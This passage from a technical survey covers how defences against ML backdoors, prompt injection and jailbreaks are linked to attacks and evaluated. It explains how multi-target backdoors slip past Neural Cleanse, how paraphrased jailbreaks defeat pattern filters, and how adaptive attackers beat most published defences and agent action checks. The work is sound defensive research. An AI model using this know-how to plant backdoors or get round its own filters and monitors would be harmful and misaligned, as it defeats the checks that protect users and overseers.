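Cinà and colleagues had to read the literature to fill each cell. MITRE's D3FEND, a knowledge graph of defences for ordinary computer systems, avoids some of this work by inferring links. Kaloroumakis and Smith report in *Toward a Knowledge Graph of Cybersecurity Countermeasures* that their team analysed more than 500 patents to build it. They first tried to answer many questions about each invention, but this took too long. They then noticed that the data a defence takes in explains much of how it works.

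D3FEND therefore connects attacks and defences through "digital artifacts", which are digital objects that an attacker or defender interacts with, such as a file, a running process or a network message. Its editors record which artifacts each attack technique touches and, separately, which artifacts each defence touches. The links follow:

R = {(a, d) : a and d both touch some artifact o}

*Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who has taken over a server and uses a technique called Dynamic Resolution to keep it in contact with a control server. The compromised server has to send requests to DNS, the internet's address system. D3FEND has an artifact for outbound DNS lookup traffic, so it can link the technique to any defence that analyses such traffic, even if no editor considered the two together.

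Linking attacks to defences through shared artifacts saves editors a lot of work. For a catalogue the size of ATLAS in August 2026, with 170 attack entries and 35 mitigations, they need only 205 lists of artifacts, one for each attack or mitigation, instead of 5,950 separate judgements, one for each pair. The artifacts also form a hierarchy. A Linux service's configuration file is a kind of configuration file, which is a kind of file, so a user can ask for defences at whichever level is useful.

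This rule can link an attack to a defence that doesn't counter it, because both may touch the same object. In the robot example, the rule would link the attack to a hash check because the attacker changes the model file and the check reads it. But the attacker published the file along with its hash, so the hashes will match. Chu's argument about layers implies that a detector cannot help if it reads nothing the attacker changed, so shared objects are more reliable for ruling detectors out than for confirming them. D3FEND can record more specific relations, such as "detects" and "counters", but a shared object alone cannot establish them.

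The method also misses defences that touch no digital object. Kaloroumakis and Smith include a strong password policy, because it changes how systems are configured, but leave out security training for staff. By the same reasoning, the method has no obvious place for a rule that the robot company buy models only from suppliers it has visited.

Some attack techniques have no direct countermeasure in D3FEND. Hasan, Shajeeb and colleagues (2025) handle these cases by "closest match plus analyst judgment" in *ISADM*, a threat-modelling method for financial technology that uses D3FEND. This is sensible if the roadmap records that the link came from an analyst. A D3FEND entry also doesn't prove that anyone uses the defence, because Kaloroumakis and Smith catalogued defences whether or not anyone had put them into practice. They report that nobody uses 40% of US patented inventions.

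D3FEND, which has since reached version 1.0 (SecurityInfoWatch, *MITRE launches D3FEND 1.0, a milestone in cybersecurity ontology*), also groups defences by tactic. Harden, Detect, Isolate and Evict correspond roughly to the labels prevent, detect, contain and recover, but Deceive has no counterpart. Kaloroumakis and Smith observe that a defender cannot evict an attacker without detecting them first. This need not hold for machine-learning models, because a buyer can fine-prune a model without knowing whether it contains a backdoor.

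### Linking through matching categories

Abbasi and colleagues link attacks to defences in another way, using what they call a mirrored taxonomy. They sort backdoor attacks and the defences against them along the same five axes: the stage at which the attacker plants the backdoor, the type of trigger, whether the poisoned examples have false labels, how the model represents the backdoor internally, and the task the model performs. A defence is a candidate for the attacks that share its position, and a position with attacks but no defences is a gap.

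For instance, filters that examine the model's internal activations are candidate defences against attacks that use visible patches and false labels in the training data. If the attacker edits the weights directly, there is nothing for those filters to find, so the candidate defences are records of where the model came from, audits of its stored versions and checks on the hardware.

Working along the axis for the stage of attack can reveal when a condition becomes true, which a list of conditions doesn't show. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks in which the seller delivers a model that looks harmless but is prepared so that changing a single bit in the device's memory activates a backdoor. The robot company could inspect the weights thoroughly on arrival and find no working backdoor, because the condition "the model contains a backdoor" becomes true only after deployment. Someone working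 along the stage axis is more likely to ask what could change after deployment, and to add integrity checks on the running device.

Matching an attack to a defence by category does not explain why the defence should work, and the result depends on the taxonomy's axes. Abbasi and colleagues place Neural Cleanse, a well-known method for finding backdoors, among the defences against patch triggers. None of their five axes records how many target classes an attack has. Li and colleagues distinguish attacks with one target class from attacks with many, but they don't sort defences this way. A reader of either survey could easily make the mistake of linking Neural Cleanse to every patch backdoor.

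### How a plausible link fails

Neural Cleanse belongs to the group that reconstructs the trigger and then repairs the model. It starts from the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's chosen class. Turning an arbitrary sign into a speed limit normally requires changing much of the image, but with the backdoor a small patch is enough. The method has four steps:

1. For each class y, search for a pattern t and a mask m, which marks where the pattern goes, that together turn trusted images into class y.
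2. Measure the size of each mask.
3. Test whether any class has an unusually small mask. If so, treat that class as the attacker's target.
4. Add the reconstructed trigger to trusted images, keep their correct labels, and train the model further so that it learns to ignore the trigger.

The search in step 1 minimises

ℓ(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t), y) + λ‖m‖₁

where f is the classifier, x a trusted image, ⊙ multiplication pixel by pixel, and ℓ a loss that is low when the model answers y. The last term penalises large masks. Step 3 gives each class an anomaly index,

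Aᵢ = |sᵢ − median(s)| / (1.482 × MAD)

where sᵢ is the size of the mask for class i, and MAD is the median distance of all the sizes from their own median. An index above 2 for a small mask counts as a sign of a backdoor. Researchers still use Neural Cleanse as a standard test, for example in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which studies backdoors that become active when a user fine-tunes the model.

Suppose the masks for a model's five classes have sizes 20, 90, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10, so the smallest mask has an index of 80/14.82, or about 5.4, and the test correctly flags its class. Now suppose the attacker has planted a separate trigger for every class, and the sizes are 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22. The highest index is 2/1.482, or about 1.35, so the model passes the test even though the attacker can make it output any of the five classes.

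Schneider and colleagues built a backdoor of this kind for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image dataset. They poisoned 2,000 training images, about 0.16% of the total, and the backdoor reached the chosen class in 80.1% of attempts. Neural Cleanse lowered this success rate only to 70.1%. With 5,000 poisoned images, it lowered the rate from 95.5% to 95.1%. Schneider and colleagues explain that Neural Cleanse looks for one anomalous class, so it is poorly suited to a backdoor that targets all of them.

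The explanation is convincing, but those figures do not prove it. Plain fine-tuning, which involves no search for an anomalous class, did about as badly, leaving attack success rates of 70.3% and 94.5%, so backdoors in large ImageNet models may simply be hard to remove.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence of the cause. They trained ten-class models with a small white square as the trigger and varied the number of target classes. With one target, the mask for that class was much smaller than the rest, and Neural Cleanse found and removed the backdoor. With two or more, the masks were all of similar size, and the method classified the model as clean. Neural Cleanse misses these attacks because it searches for a pattern that sends every image to one class, while the attacker's square sends different kinds of image to different classes.

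Other versions of the attack make different parts of Neural Cleanse fail. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), the trigger worked on images from only one class. The true target was class 7, but Neural Cleanse flagged classes 0, 1 and 2. *BadEncoder* (2021) put the backdoor in an image encoder, a component that turns images into numerical features for other models to use. An encoder has no classes, so Neural Cleanse cannot run on it, and it detected no backdoor in the classifiers that the researchers built on the encoder.

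With only two classes the test can never raise an alarm, as *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) proves. If the masks have sizes s₁ and s₂, the median lies halfway between them. Both sizes are then |s₂ − s₁|/2 from the median, which is also the MAD, so

A₁ = A₂ = 1/1.482 ≈ 0.67

whatever the sizes are. A company that bought a classifier to separate "stop" from "go" would always get a clean result.

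The method can also find a convincing trigger where there is no backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports reconstructed triggers with near-perfect success for classes that nobody had poisoned. One looked like an aeroplane, so the model's answer of "airplane" was reasonable. Such patterns are a form of evasion that works on many images at once. An attacker who found one could reach the same goal on a model with no backdoor, and a roadmap that covers only backdoors would not address this attack.

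A defence that only partly succeeds may still be useful, depending on whether its link to the attack is labelled as detection or trigger recovery. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Neural Cleanse flagged three classes of a model with many targets but failed to reconstruct the true triggers for two of them. The researchers count this as a success for the attack, because the attacker could still use it. A buyer who only wants to know whether to reject the model might disagree, since one correct flag is enough for detection.

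Linking Neural Cleanse to every patch backdoor wrongly treats a common feature as a necessary condition. A backdoor attack needs a backdoor, a trigger and a match between them, but it does not need one class to stand out from the others. For each assumption in a roadmap, the team should therefore ask whether the attacker has to satisfy it and, if not, what the attacker would give up by violating it.

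An attacker who can only slip images into another party's training data succeeds less often when using several target classes instead of one. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, which used simple attacks and poisoned 0.2% of the data, success fell from 87.8% with one target class to 43.8% with ten. They recovered part of the loss by choosing more carefully which classes to send to which targets. But the seller of the road-sign classifier controls the whole training process and can use as much poison as the backdoor needs, so the robot company should expect this escape to be easy.

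Fine-pruning is also a weaker candidate if the attacker's target depends on the original class. Wang and colleagues point out that the model must then recognise the original class before it can give the attacker's answer. The backdoor therefore relies on much the same neurons as ordinary recognition, and deleting inactive ones does little. This one change by the attacker can defeat both methods for removing the backdoor, but it does not affect the rule that the robot slows down at mapped junctions.

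## Testing whether a defence counters the attack it is linked to

Before relying on a link between an attack and a defence, a team needs an experiment that could have shown the link to be wrong. For example, Neural Cleanse seemed to counter patch backdoors until researchers tried an attack with two target classes. In a good experiment, the team measures the attack with and without the defence, changes one defence at a time, tries several forms of the attack, includes an attacker who knows about the defence, and checks how much the defence disrupts normal work. Few published tests include all of these steps.

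### Comparing with an undefended system

An attack success rate measured with a defence in place means little without the rate for the same system undefended. If the two rates are S_d and S₀, the share of successful attacks that the defence prevents is

E = 1 − S_d / S₀

E is undefined when S₀ is zero, and a handful of cases can change it completely when S₀ is close to zero. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its tests of ten defences against indirect prompt injection. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as banking while reading text that an attacker may have altered. The benchmark's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Any defence added to that agent would appear excellent, even one that fails on other models.

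Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with part of their test in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They studied Progent, which checks each of an agent's tool calls against a set of permission rules. The attack never succeeded on their office tasks, with or without Progent. To rule out a broken experiment, they read the log of a typical task and found that the injected text had reached the model, which ignored it. These tasks can't show whether Progent stops the attack, but the reported averages include them. On average, attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2% with the office tasks, and from about 38.7% to 6.4% without them. E is 84% either way, but 6.4% is the better guide to the remaining risk on tasks where the attack can work.

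A test should also compare how much of its normal work the agent completes with and without the defence. Narisetty and colleagues found that, during an attack, Progent reduced the share of users' tasks the agent completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and increased calls to the language model about 15-fold. Ma and colleagues found a much smaller drop in completed tasks with Progent, at most seven percentage points, but they measured it without an attack. The choice of model may also explain much of the difference, since Narisetty and colleagues used a model with only 7 billion parameters both to run the agent and to write Progent's rules.

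A filter disrupts normal work mainly through false positives, and even a low rate can be too high. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 documents a day, five of them malicious, and a filter catches 95% of malicious documents but also flags 2% of harmless ones. It will flag about five malicious documents and 200 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 43 is correct. If the filter deletes whatever it flags, the agent loses about 200 legitimate documents a day. When there was no attack in the *AutoDojo* tests, PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, reduced the number of tasks completed by between a quarter and a half.

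### A rate limit that seemed to stop jailbreaks

Most real systems have several defences at once, which makes it hard to tell which one stopped an attack. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tried to separate them by building four versions of a simulated language-model service:

- The first had no defences.
- The second had only a refusal filter, which rejects prompts that match any of eight patterns common in known jailbreaks.
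- The third had only "budget controls": a cap on the length of responses, a list of permitted models, and a limit of five requests per second from one network address.
- The fourth had all of these, and also required a login to see the service's tools and removed credentials from text.

An automated scanner then attacked each version with 17 probes from five categories in OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications. One probe can produce several findings, each a sign of vulnerable behaviour in a response.

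| Category | No defence | Refusal filter only | Budget controls only | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency (tools open to anyone) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leak of the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **40** | **25** | **6** | **0** |

Someone building a roadmap from this table would link budget controls to four of the five categories, including jailbreaks. But none of these controls examines what the user asks for, so there is no obvious reason they should stop a jailbreak.

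Maiorano traced the result to the rate limit. The scanner sent all its probes in sequence from one address, and some probes involved several requests, including one burst of ten. Once the scanner had exceeded the limit, the service rejected the requests that followed, including jailbreaks that would otherwise have worked, and the scanner recorded no finding. A real attacker who sends a single jailbreak never reaches the limit. The link from budget controls to jailbreaks is therefore false, even though all ten repetitions gave the same result.

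The refusal filter removed 15 of the 40 findings and the budget controls removed 34, so the two defences must have removed at least 9 of the same findings. The defences work in unrelated ways, so this overlap needs an explanation before it goes into a roadmap.

The link from budget controls to the disclosure of sensitive information has the same flaw. The disclosure probes needed several steps, and the rate limit interrupted them before the leak. Maiorano calls this protection coincidental in the discussion but lists it among the results in the conclusion. An attacker who paused between steps could presumably get the information. The company could also reintroduce the leak by raising the limit for its heaviest users, a capacity change that nobody would expect to have that effect.

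The experiment did not strictly change one defence at a time, because the budget controls are three separate measures. Testing the rate limit alone would have exposed the problem sooner. Similarly, the paper concludes that only the full set stops excessive agency, but the full set adds two measures at once. One of them, the login requirement, was not tested alone and may well be enough without the other.

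The full set has six defences, so testing every combination would take 64 (2⁶) versions of the service. A team can learn most of what it needs from 14 versions: one with no defences, one with all six, six with a single defence each, and six with a single defence missing. Testing a defence alone shows what it can do by itself, and removing it from the full set shows whether the others make it redundant.

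### Changing the wording and the target

In a second experiment, Maiorano tested how much the results depended on the exact wording of the prompts. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote five paraphrases of each of 60 attack prompts, with instructions to keep the intent and avoid the original's trigger words. The refusal filter blocked 20% of the original jailbreaks and 5% of the paraphrased ones. For prompts meant to reveal the system prompt, the share blocked fell from 25% to zero.

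The filter's block rates before rewording matter more than how far they fell afterwards. The filter had removed every jailbreak finding in the first experiment, but it blocked only a fifth of the jailbreaks in a larger collection, even before anyone reworded them. The 25-point figure is also imprecise because it comes from two blocked prompts out of eight. Because the filter matches typical phrases, avoiding those phrases was bound to defeat it. The result is good evidence against filters of this kind, but not against classifiers that try to judge a prompt's meaning.

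The rate limit also distorted an early run of this experiment. The versions with budget controls appeared to block at least 98% of prompts because the test was sending them too quickly. When Maiorano slowed it down, budget controls alone blocked none and the full set blocked 10%, the same as the refusal filter. Another error came from counting any response that contained "I'm sorry" as a refusal, although the simulated service used those words in its ordinary replies.

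The four services are simple programs that mostly repeat the prompt back. They do no useful work, so the experiment cannot measure how many legitimate requests each defence would block. Ten repetitions gave identical counts because the programs always respond in the same way to a given prompt, so the consistency does not indicate how much a real model's behaviour would vary. Maiorano also tested a fifth version with Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the filter, and it blocked exactly as many prompts as the filter alone. The model's own safety training may still have contributed, because the test counted a refusal only if it contained a particular phrase, and Gemini may have refused in other words.

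Changing the benchmark can affect a defence's test results as much as rewording the attack. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for running many prompt-injection tests in a common format, reports that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others. A team should therefore test with attacks from several sources, preferring attacks that resemble the one in its roadmap.

### How researchers have tested backdoor defences

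Tests of backdoor defences have many of the same weaknesses. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers published between 2018 and 2025, nearly all at nine leading security or AI conferences. About 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small images with ten classes each, and only about 20% on ImageNet. Around 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, fewer than half reported the model's accuracy on clean images, and only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run. None of the five most popular test attacks was newer than 2021.

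The researchers then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with five attacks, four network architectures, three datasets and either 15 or 16 defences (the paper gives both numbers). There were 2,798 successful runs, not counting timeouts and two detection methods, and these took more than 170 days of computing time.

Their results for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, show why attack success alone is not enough to judge a defence. The table gives averages across attacks and architectures for four of the defences.

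| Defence | When it acts | Attack success, 1% of data poisoned | Accuracy on clean images, 1% of data poisoned | Accuracy on clean images, nothing poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD | After training | 0.1% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Metasift | Before training | 22.7% | 12.3% | 12.6% |
| PDB | During training | 36.7% | 64.8% | 71.6% |
| BadExpert | After training | 73.9% | 82.1% | 82.4% |

AIBD stopped nearly every attack, but only by breaking the model, which then misclassified about 97% of ordinary images. It would rank first if defences were compared on attack success alone. The last column matters to anyone who applies a defence as a precaution, because a company that treats every model it downloads will mostly be treating clean ones, and each treatment will have the drawback shown there.

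The ranking of defences changes with the dataset. On ImageNet, Metasift was the only defence tested that both kept accuracy between roughly 66% and 80% and held attack success to 1% or less. PDB, one of the better choices on the smaller images, did not finish within ten hours. A company with large, varied photographs would therefore have misjudged both defences if it had relied on a link tested on CIFAR-100. Each defence ran with its default settings, so careful tuning might improve some of these results.

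Testing a defence against harder attacks does not remove the need to test it against easy ones. BadNets is among the oldest and simplest backdoor attacks, yet it succeeded 93.8% of the time on CIFAR-100 against a defence called compatibility clustering. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single run could have made a poor defence look good by chance.

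### Attackers who know about the defence

Paraphrasing and new datasets vary the attack without regard to the defence, but a determined attacker will study the defence for weaknesses. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defender has fully specified the defence, by someone who uses that knowledge and is restricted only by the threat model.

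They also recommended a stricter way to combine the results of several attacks. Let f(a(x)) be 1 if the model withstands attack a on input x, and 0 if it does not. Many papers report the score against the single most effective attack:

min_a mean_x f(a(x))

The stricter score lets the attacker choose the best attack for each input:

mean_x min_a f(a(x))

Suppose one attack works on half of the inputs and another works on the other half. The first formula gives a score of 50% and the second gives zero. An attacker who can try both will always succeed, so the second score is the right one.

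Researchers working on image classifiers took up adaptive testing quickly but often did it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all 13 published defences they examined, almost all of which their inventors had tested with adaptive attacks. Many of those original tests had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. The label "adaptive" is therefore weak evidence of a good test unless the paper explains how the researchers tailored the attack.

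The same thing has since happened in research on language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success in their original evaluations. The defences relied on carefully worded prompts, extra training, filters, or secrets hidden from the attacker. The researchers attacked them with three automated methods, based on gradients, reinforcement learning and search, and through a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

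Attack success rose above 90% for most of the 12 defences. For two defences based on prompt wording, it rose from as low as 1% under fixed attacks to more than 95%. PIGuard did better than the other filters, with an attack success rate of 71%. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded in every case. A team that tests only with automated tools may therefore miss attacks that people would find.

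The tests were demanding because the attackers had large computing budgets, and those facing filters could see the filter's confidence score, which an outsider often can't. The researchers also warn against using their figures to rank the defences, because the benchmarks differed. Even so, the study showed that for most of these defences, the original evidence gave almost no indication of how they would do against a capable attacker. None of the 12 works by restricting what an agent is permitted to do, so the study does not settle how well that approach would work.

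Ma and colleagues included such defences and used a much weaker attacker, who had six rounds to improve the attack and could see only whether each attempt succeeded. The table gives attack success for an agent running on GPT-4o mini.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters text the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters text the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% |
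| ProtectAI | Filters text the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions, with a model judging some instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Progent, which also restricts actions, allowed 7.7% under the adaptive attack. CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from and limits what the agent can do with it, was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced completed tasks the most on four of the five models. Restricting actions seems to withstand adaptive attacks better than filtering does, though the reduction in completed tasks varies between designs.

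The adaptive attack's success rate against PIGuard also depended on the user's request. The attack succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the whole task, but 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever some document required. A roadmap that links PIGuard to prompt injection should include this condition, because a team can often tell in advance which kind of request its users will make.

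PIGuard's three results, 0%, 28% and 71%, come from different experiments, but they show how much an attack's success rate depends on the attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low attack success rates under fixed attacks had rates of up to 50% under adaptive ones. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive ones covered only 40, from a subset described as vulnerable.

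### When an attack fails to beat a defence

When an adaptive attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attack may be weak. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack specifically for Progent, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. A competent attacker should do at least as well as the standard attack, since they could always use it instead. The researchers suspect that their changes also made the injected text less persuasive to the agent.

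Taking the more successful of the two attacks for each group of tasks gives success rates of 3.7% for banking, 10.8% for the messaging service Slack and zero for office work, an average of about 4.8%. This is a fairer estimate than 2.6%, and still far below the 25.8% measured without the defence. The researchers work for a company building its own security tools on the same principle, but they acknowledge these limits and call the result preliminary.

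*RAISED* (2026), which presents a way to train agents to resist prompt injection, interprets failed attacks more strictly. Its researchers ran an existing tool that learns to attack a particular defence, but in most configurations the tool never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. They did not count this as evidence of robustness, and claimed only that their method resists fixed attacks. Before crediting a defence with withstanding an attack, a team should check that the same attacker can beat an undefended system and, ideally, a weaker defence.

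The number of attempts matters as well. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks. Prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)^k

which is about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The real figures are lower, probably because some scenarios resist repeated attempts much better than others. Even so, a defender whose attacker can keep trying would be badly misled by the 4.7%.

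In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to get models to reveal secrets, across nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that didn't fail was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each response before the user received it, which had no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

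Those 15,000 attacks all came from one attacking system, so they were not a random sample of everything attackers might try. The same result from a random sample would put the true rate of leaks below about 3/15,000, or 0.02%, with 95% confidence. The test is strong evidence for a narrow link between this filter and leaks of known secrets through the model's responses, but it doesn't show whether the filter would stop an agent from sending the same secrets out by email.

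### Attacks without a public test

For some attacks, a team will find no public benchmark. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, collected attacks on language models from 932 papers, added some from their own reasoning, and sorted the resulting 507 types by the attacker's target and the layer of defence the attack gets past. They then checked which combinations the major benchmarks HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover. Each cell in the table gives the number of attack types, in bold if at least one of the three benchmarks covers that combination.

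| Target | Priority of instructions | Resistance to persuasion | Input filters | Text-only safeguards | Trust in outside data | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | **78** | **108** | **125** | **53** | 0 | 13 |
| Control of the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | **45** | 0 |
| Theft of information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | **0** | 13 |
| Disruption of the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

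The benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells, including two that HarmBench covers only partly. Three further benchmarks covered no additional cells. No benchmark tests attacks that disrupt the service or attacks on a model's internals, such as changing its activations while it runs.

Counting attack types instead of cells gives a much better figure, because the bold cells contain 409 of the 507 types, or 81%. The benchmarks cover the attacks that researchers write about most. This coverage is of little use to a company mainly worried that an attacker will run up its bills or make its service unusably slow. Iyer and colleagues cite one attack that made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for).

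The individual counts are less reliable than the overall pattern. For example, two benchmarks test the theft of information through outside data, but the table lists no attack of that type. A language model did most of the sorting, and human checkers agreed with it on 92% of 200 sampled cases. The researchers worked out by hand what each benchmark covers, so the empty row and column do not depend on the model's judgement.

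The audit covers only public benchmarks and leaves out attacks during training, such as poisoning and backdoors. Its empty cells mark missing tests, unlike those in Chu's grid for agents, which mark missing defences. An attack with an empty cell in the audit may therefore still have a good defence that nobody has measured in a standard way.

Researchers have begun to test defences against disruption in individual papers. *Bounded Autonomy* (November 2026) tested a method that limits how much an agent can consume. Against an attack that makes tools return enormous outputs, the method reduced consumption by 74%, from about 720,000 tokens to 186,000. Against an attack that keeps filling up the agent's context, it reduced consumption by only about 14%, from 221,000 tokens to 189,000. The effect on completed tasks also varied with the attack. A roadmap that links this method to "resource exhaustion"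 in general would omit the fivefold difference between the two percentage reductions.

A team can write its own test, but it will need to measure more than the number of successful attacks. Iyer and colleagues recommend recording the tokens, time and cost of each request, whether the answer is still correct, and how many requests the attacker can send.

### Grading a link

A roadmap should record how strong the evidence is for each link. ATLAS's maturity levels grade the evidence that an attack is real, and a similar scale can grade the evidence that a defence counters it.

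| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0. Argued only | A stated reason why the defence should work |
| 1. Fixed attacks | Attack success with and without the defence, for attacks chosen in advance |
| 2. Varied attacks | Also tests the defence alone, with several forms of the attack, and measures normal work and false positives |
| 3. Adaptive attack in the laboratory | Also includes an attacker who targets this defence and can beat an undefended system |
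| 4. Adaptive attack in the deployed system | The same, with the team's own model, data, tools and permissions |

The grade describes the evidence and not the quality of the defence, so the result belongs next to it.

| Link | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget controls to jailbreaks | Remove | The rate limit interrupted the scanner |
| Chu's complete recipe for memory poisoning | 0 | No experiment tested the parts together |
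| Refusal filter to jailbreaks | 1 | Blocked 20% of prompts, and 5% after paraphrase; normal work not measured |
| Metasift to backdoors in ImageNet models | 2 | Attack success of 1% or less; badly damages models trained on CIFAR-100 |
| PIGuard to indirect prompt injection | 3 | 28% of attacks succeeded on one model, and 71% with a stronger attacker |
| Progent to indirect prompt injection | 3 | 7.7% of attacks succeeded on one model; the cost to normal work varied widely |

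PIGuard has a higher grade than Metasift because researchers have tested it harder. A team that sorted its roadmap by grade alone would put PIGuard near the top, even though those tests found serious weaknesses.

A published study cannot justify grade 4 for a link on somebody else's system. The team has to run that test itself, preferably on a copy of its system with the real tools and permissions but dummy credentials. It should measure what the system did rather than what the model wrote. For prompt injection, that means checking whether the email was sent or the file changed.

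Containment is easier to test than prevention because the team doesn't need a successful attack on the model. It can assume the attacker already controls the agent and attempt the forbidden action itself. Cline's developers, for example, could have logged in with their agent's permissions and tried to write a harmless file to the shared cache. If the nightly release job had then loaded the file, they would have known that the agent was not isolated from their publishing credentials.

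A grade 4 result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out that changing a defence after an evaluation requires a new adaptive attack, and the same reasoning applies to adding a new model, tool or permission. The team should therefore record the date of each test and the version tested, and lower the link to grade 3 or below after any such change until they have repeated the test.

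## Choosing a set of defences that work together

For most attacks, a good roadmap lists several candidate defences, each with an evidence grade. A team that deploys the three with the best results may get much less protection than those results suggest, because defences often miss the same attacks and sometimes one undoes another. Each defence also adds false alarms and delays.

### When defences miss the same attacks

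Suppose two defences each let through 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, together they let through 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the same attacks defeat both, they still let through 10%, and the second defence adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for the cases in between:

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that get past each defence alone, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. When both shares are 10%, P is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of successful attacks.

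*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap for checks on an agent's actions. Before an agent runs a command, fixed rules can search the command for dangerous patterns, or a second language model can judge whether it is safe. Yang tested such checks on 560 actions that they should have blocked, and the table shows how often they missed one.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected together, if independent | Measured together |
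|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between the two models' failures. Using two models was still better than using one, but it left almost five times as many misses as would be expected if their failures were independent.

A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other checks. For each possible set of three models, Yang counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but a further check caught. Across the four sets, the fixed rules caught 86 and a fourth model caught 22. These counts treat passing an action to a human as a miss. If that counts as a catch, the figures are 31 and 21, so the advantage of the rules depends partly on whether anyone reviews what the models pass on. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's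 own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that the models had missed.

No attacker in this experiment tried to get around the checks. Someone who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them, and even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a collection they were not written for.

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attackers who knew the defences. They put seven defences against jailbreaks around Vicuna, an older open model, and attacked each defence separately. They warn that no formula can combine these results, because the attacker writes a different prompt for each defence. Two defences may both fail on the same harmful request even though no single prompt gets past both. The only reliable test is to attack the assembled system. When they attacked it, more attacks succeeded than the separate results predicted, in every comparison precise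 enough to tell. The system also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% that the separate results predicted.

Some overlap occurs regardless of the defences, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on the undefended model, the two runs had a correlation of 0.62 in which requests succeeded. None of the 21 pairs of defences had a correlation measurably above that. A team may therefore be unable to remove the overlap by choosing more varied designs.

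### Combining jailbreak defences across stages

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, present CASCADE, a procedure for choosing which jailbreak defences to combine. They started with 19 attacks and 15 defences, far too many to test in every combination, and narrowed them down in four steps:

1. Group similar attacks, give each group a fixed number of queries, and run them on six undefended models, from Vicuna to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Keep the most effective attacks. This left five.
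2. Sort the defences by stage: guards that screen the prompt, changes to the prompt, and guards that screen the answer. Measure how each defence, or combination within a stage, affects answers to ordinary questions from Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Among combinations of the same size, keep the four that preserve quality best.
3. Test what remains against the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which are easy enough to jailbreak that differences show up. Choose the best options at each stage for security, answer quality or memory use.
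4. Combine these across stages, and repeat the quality and attack tests.

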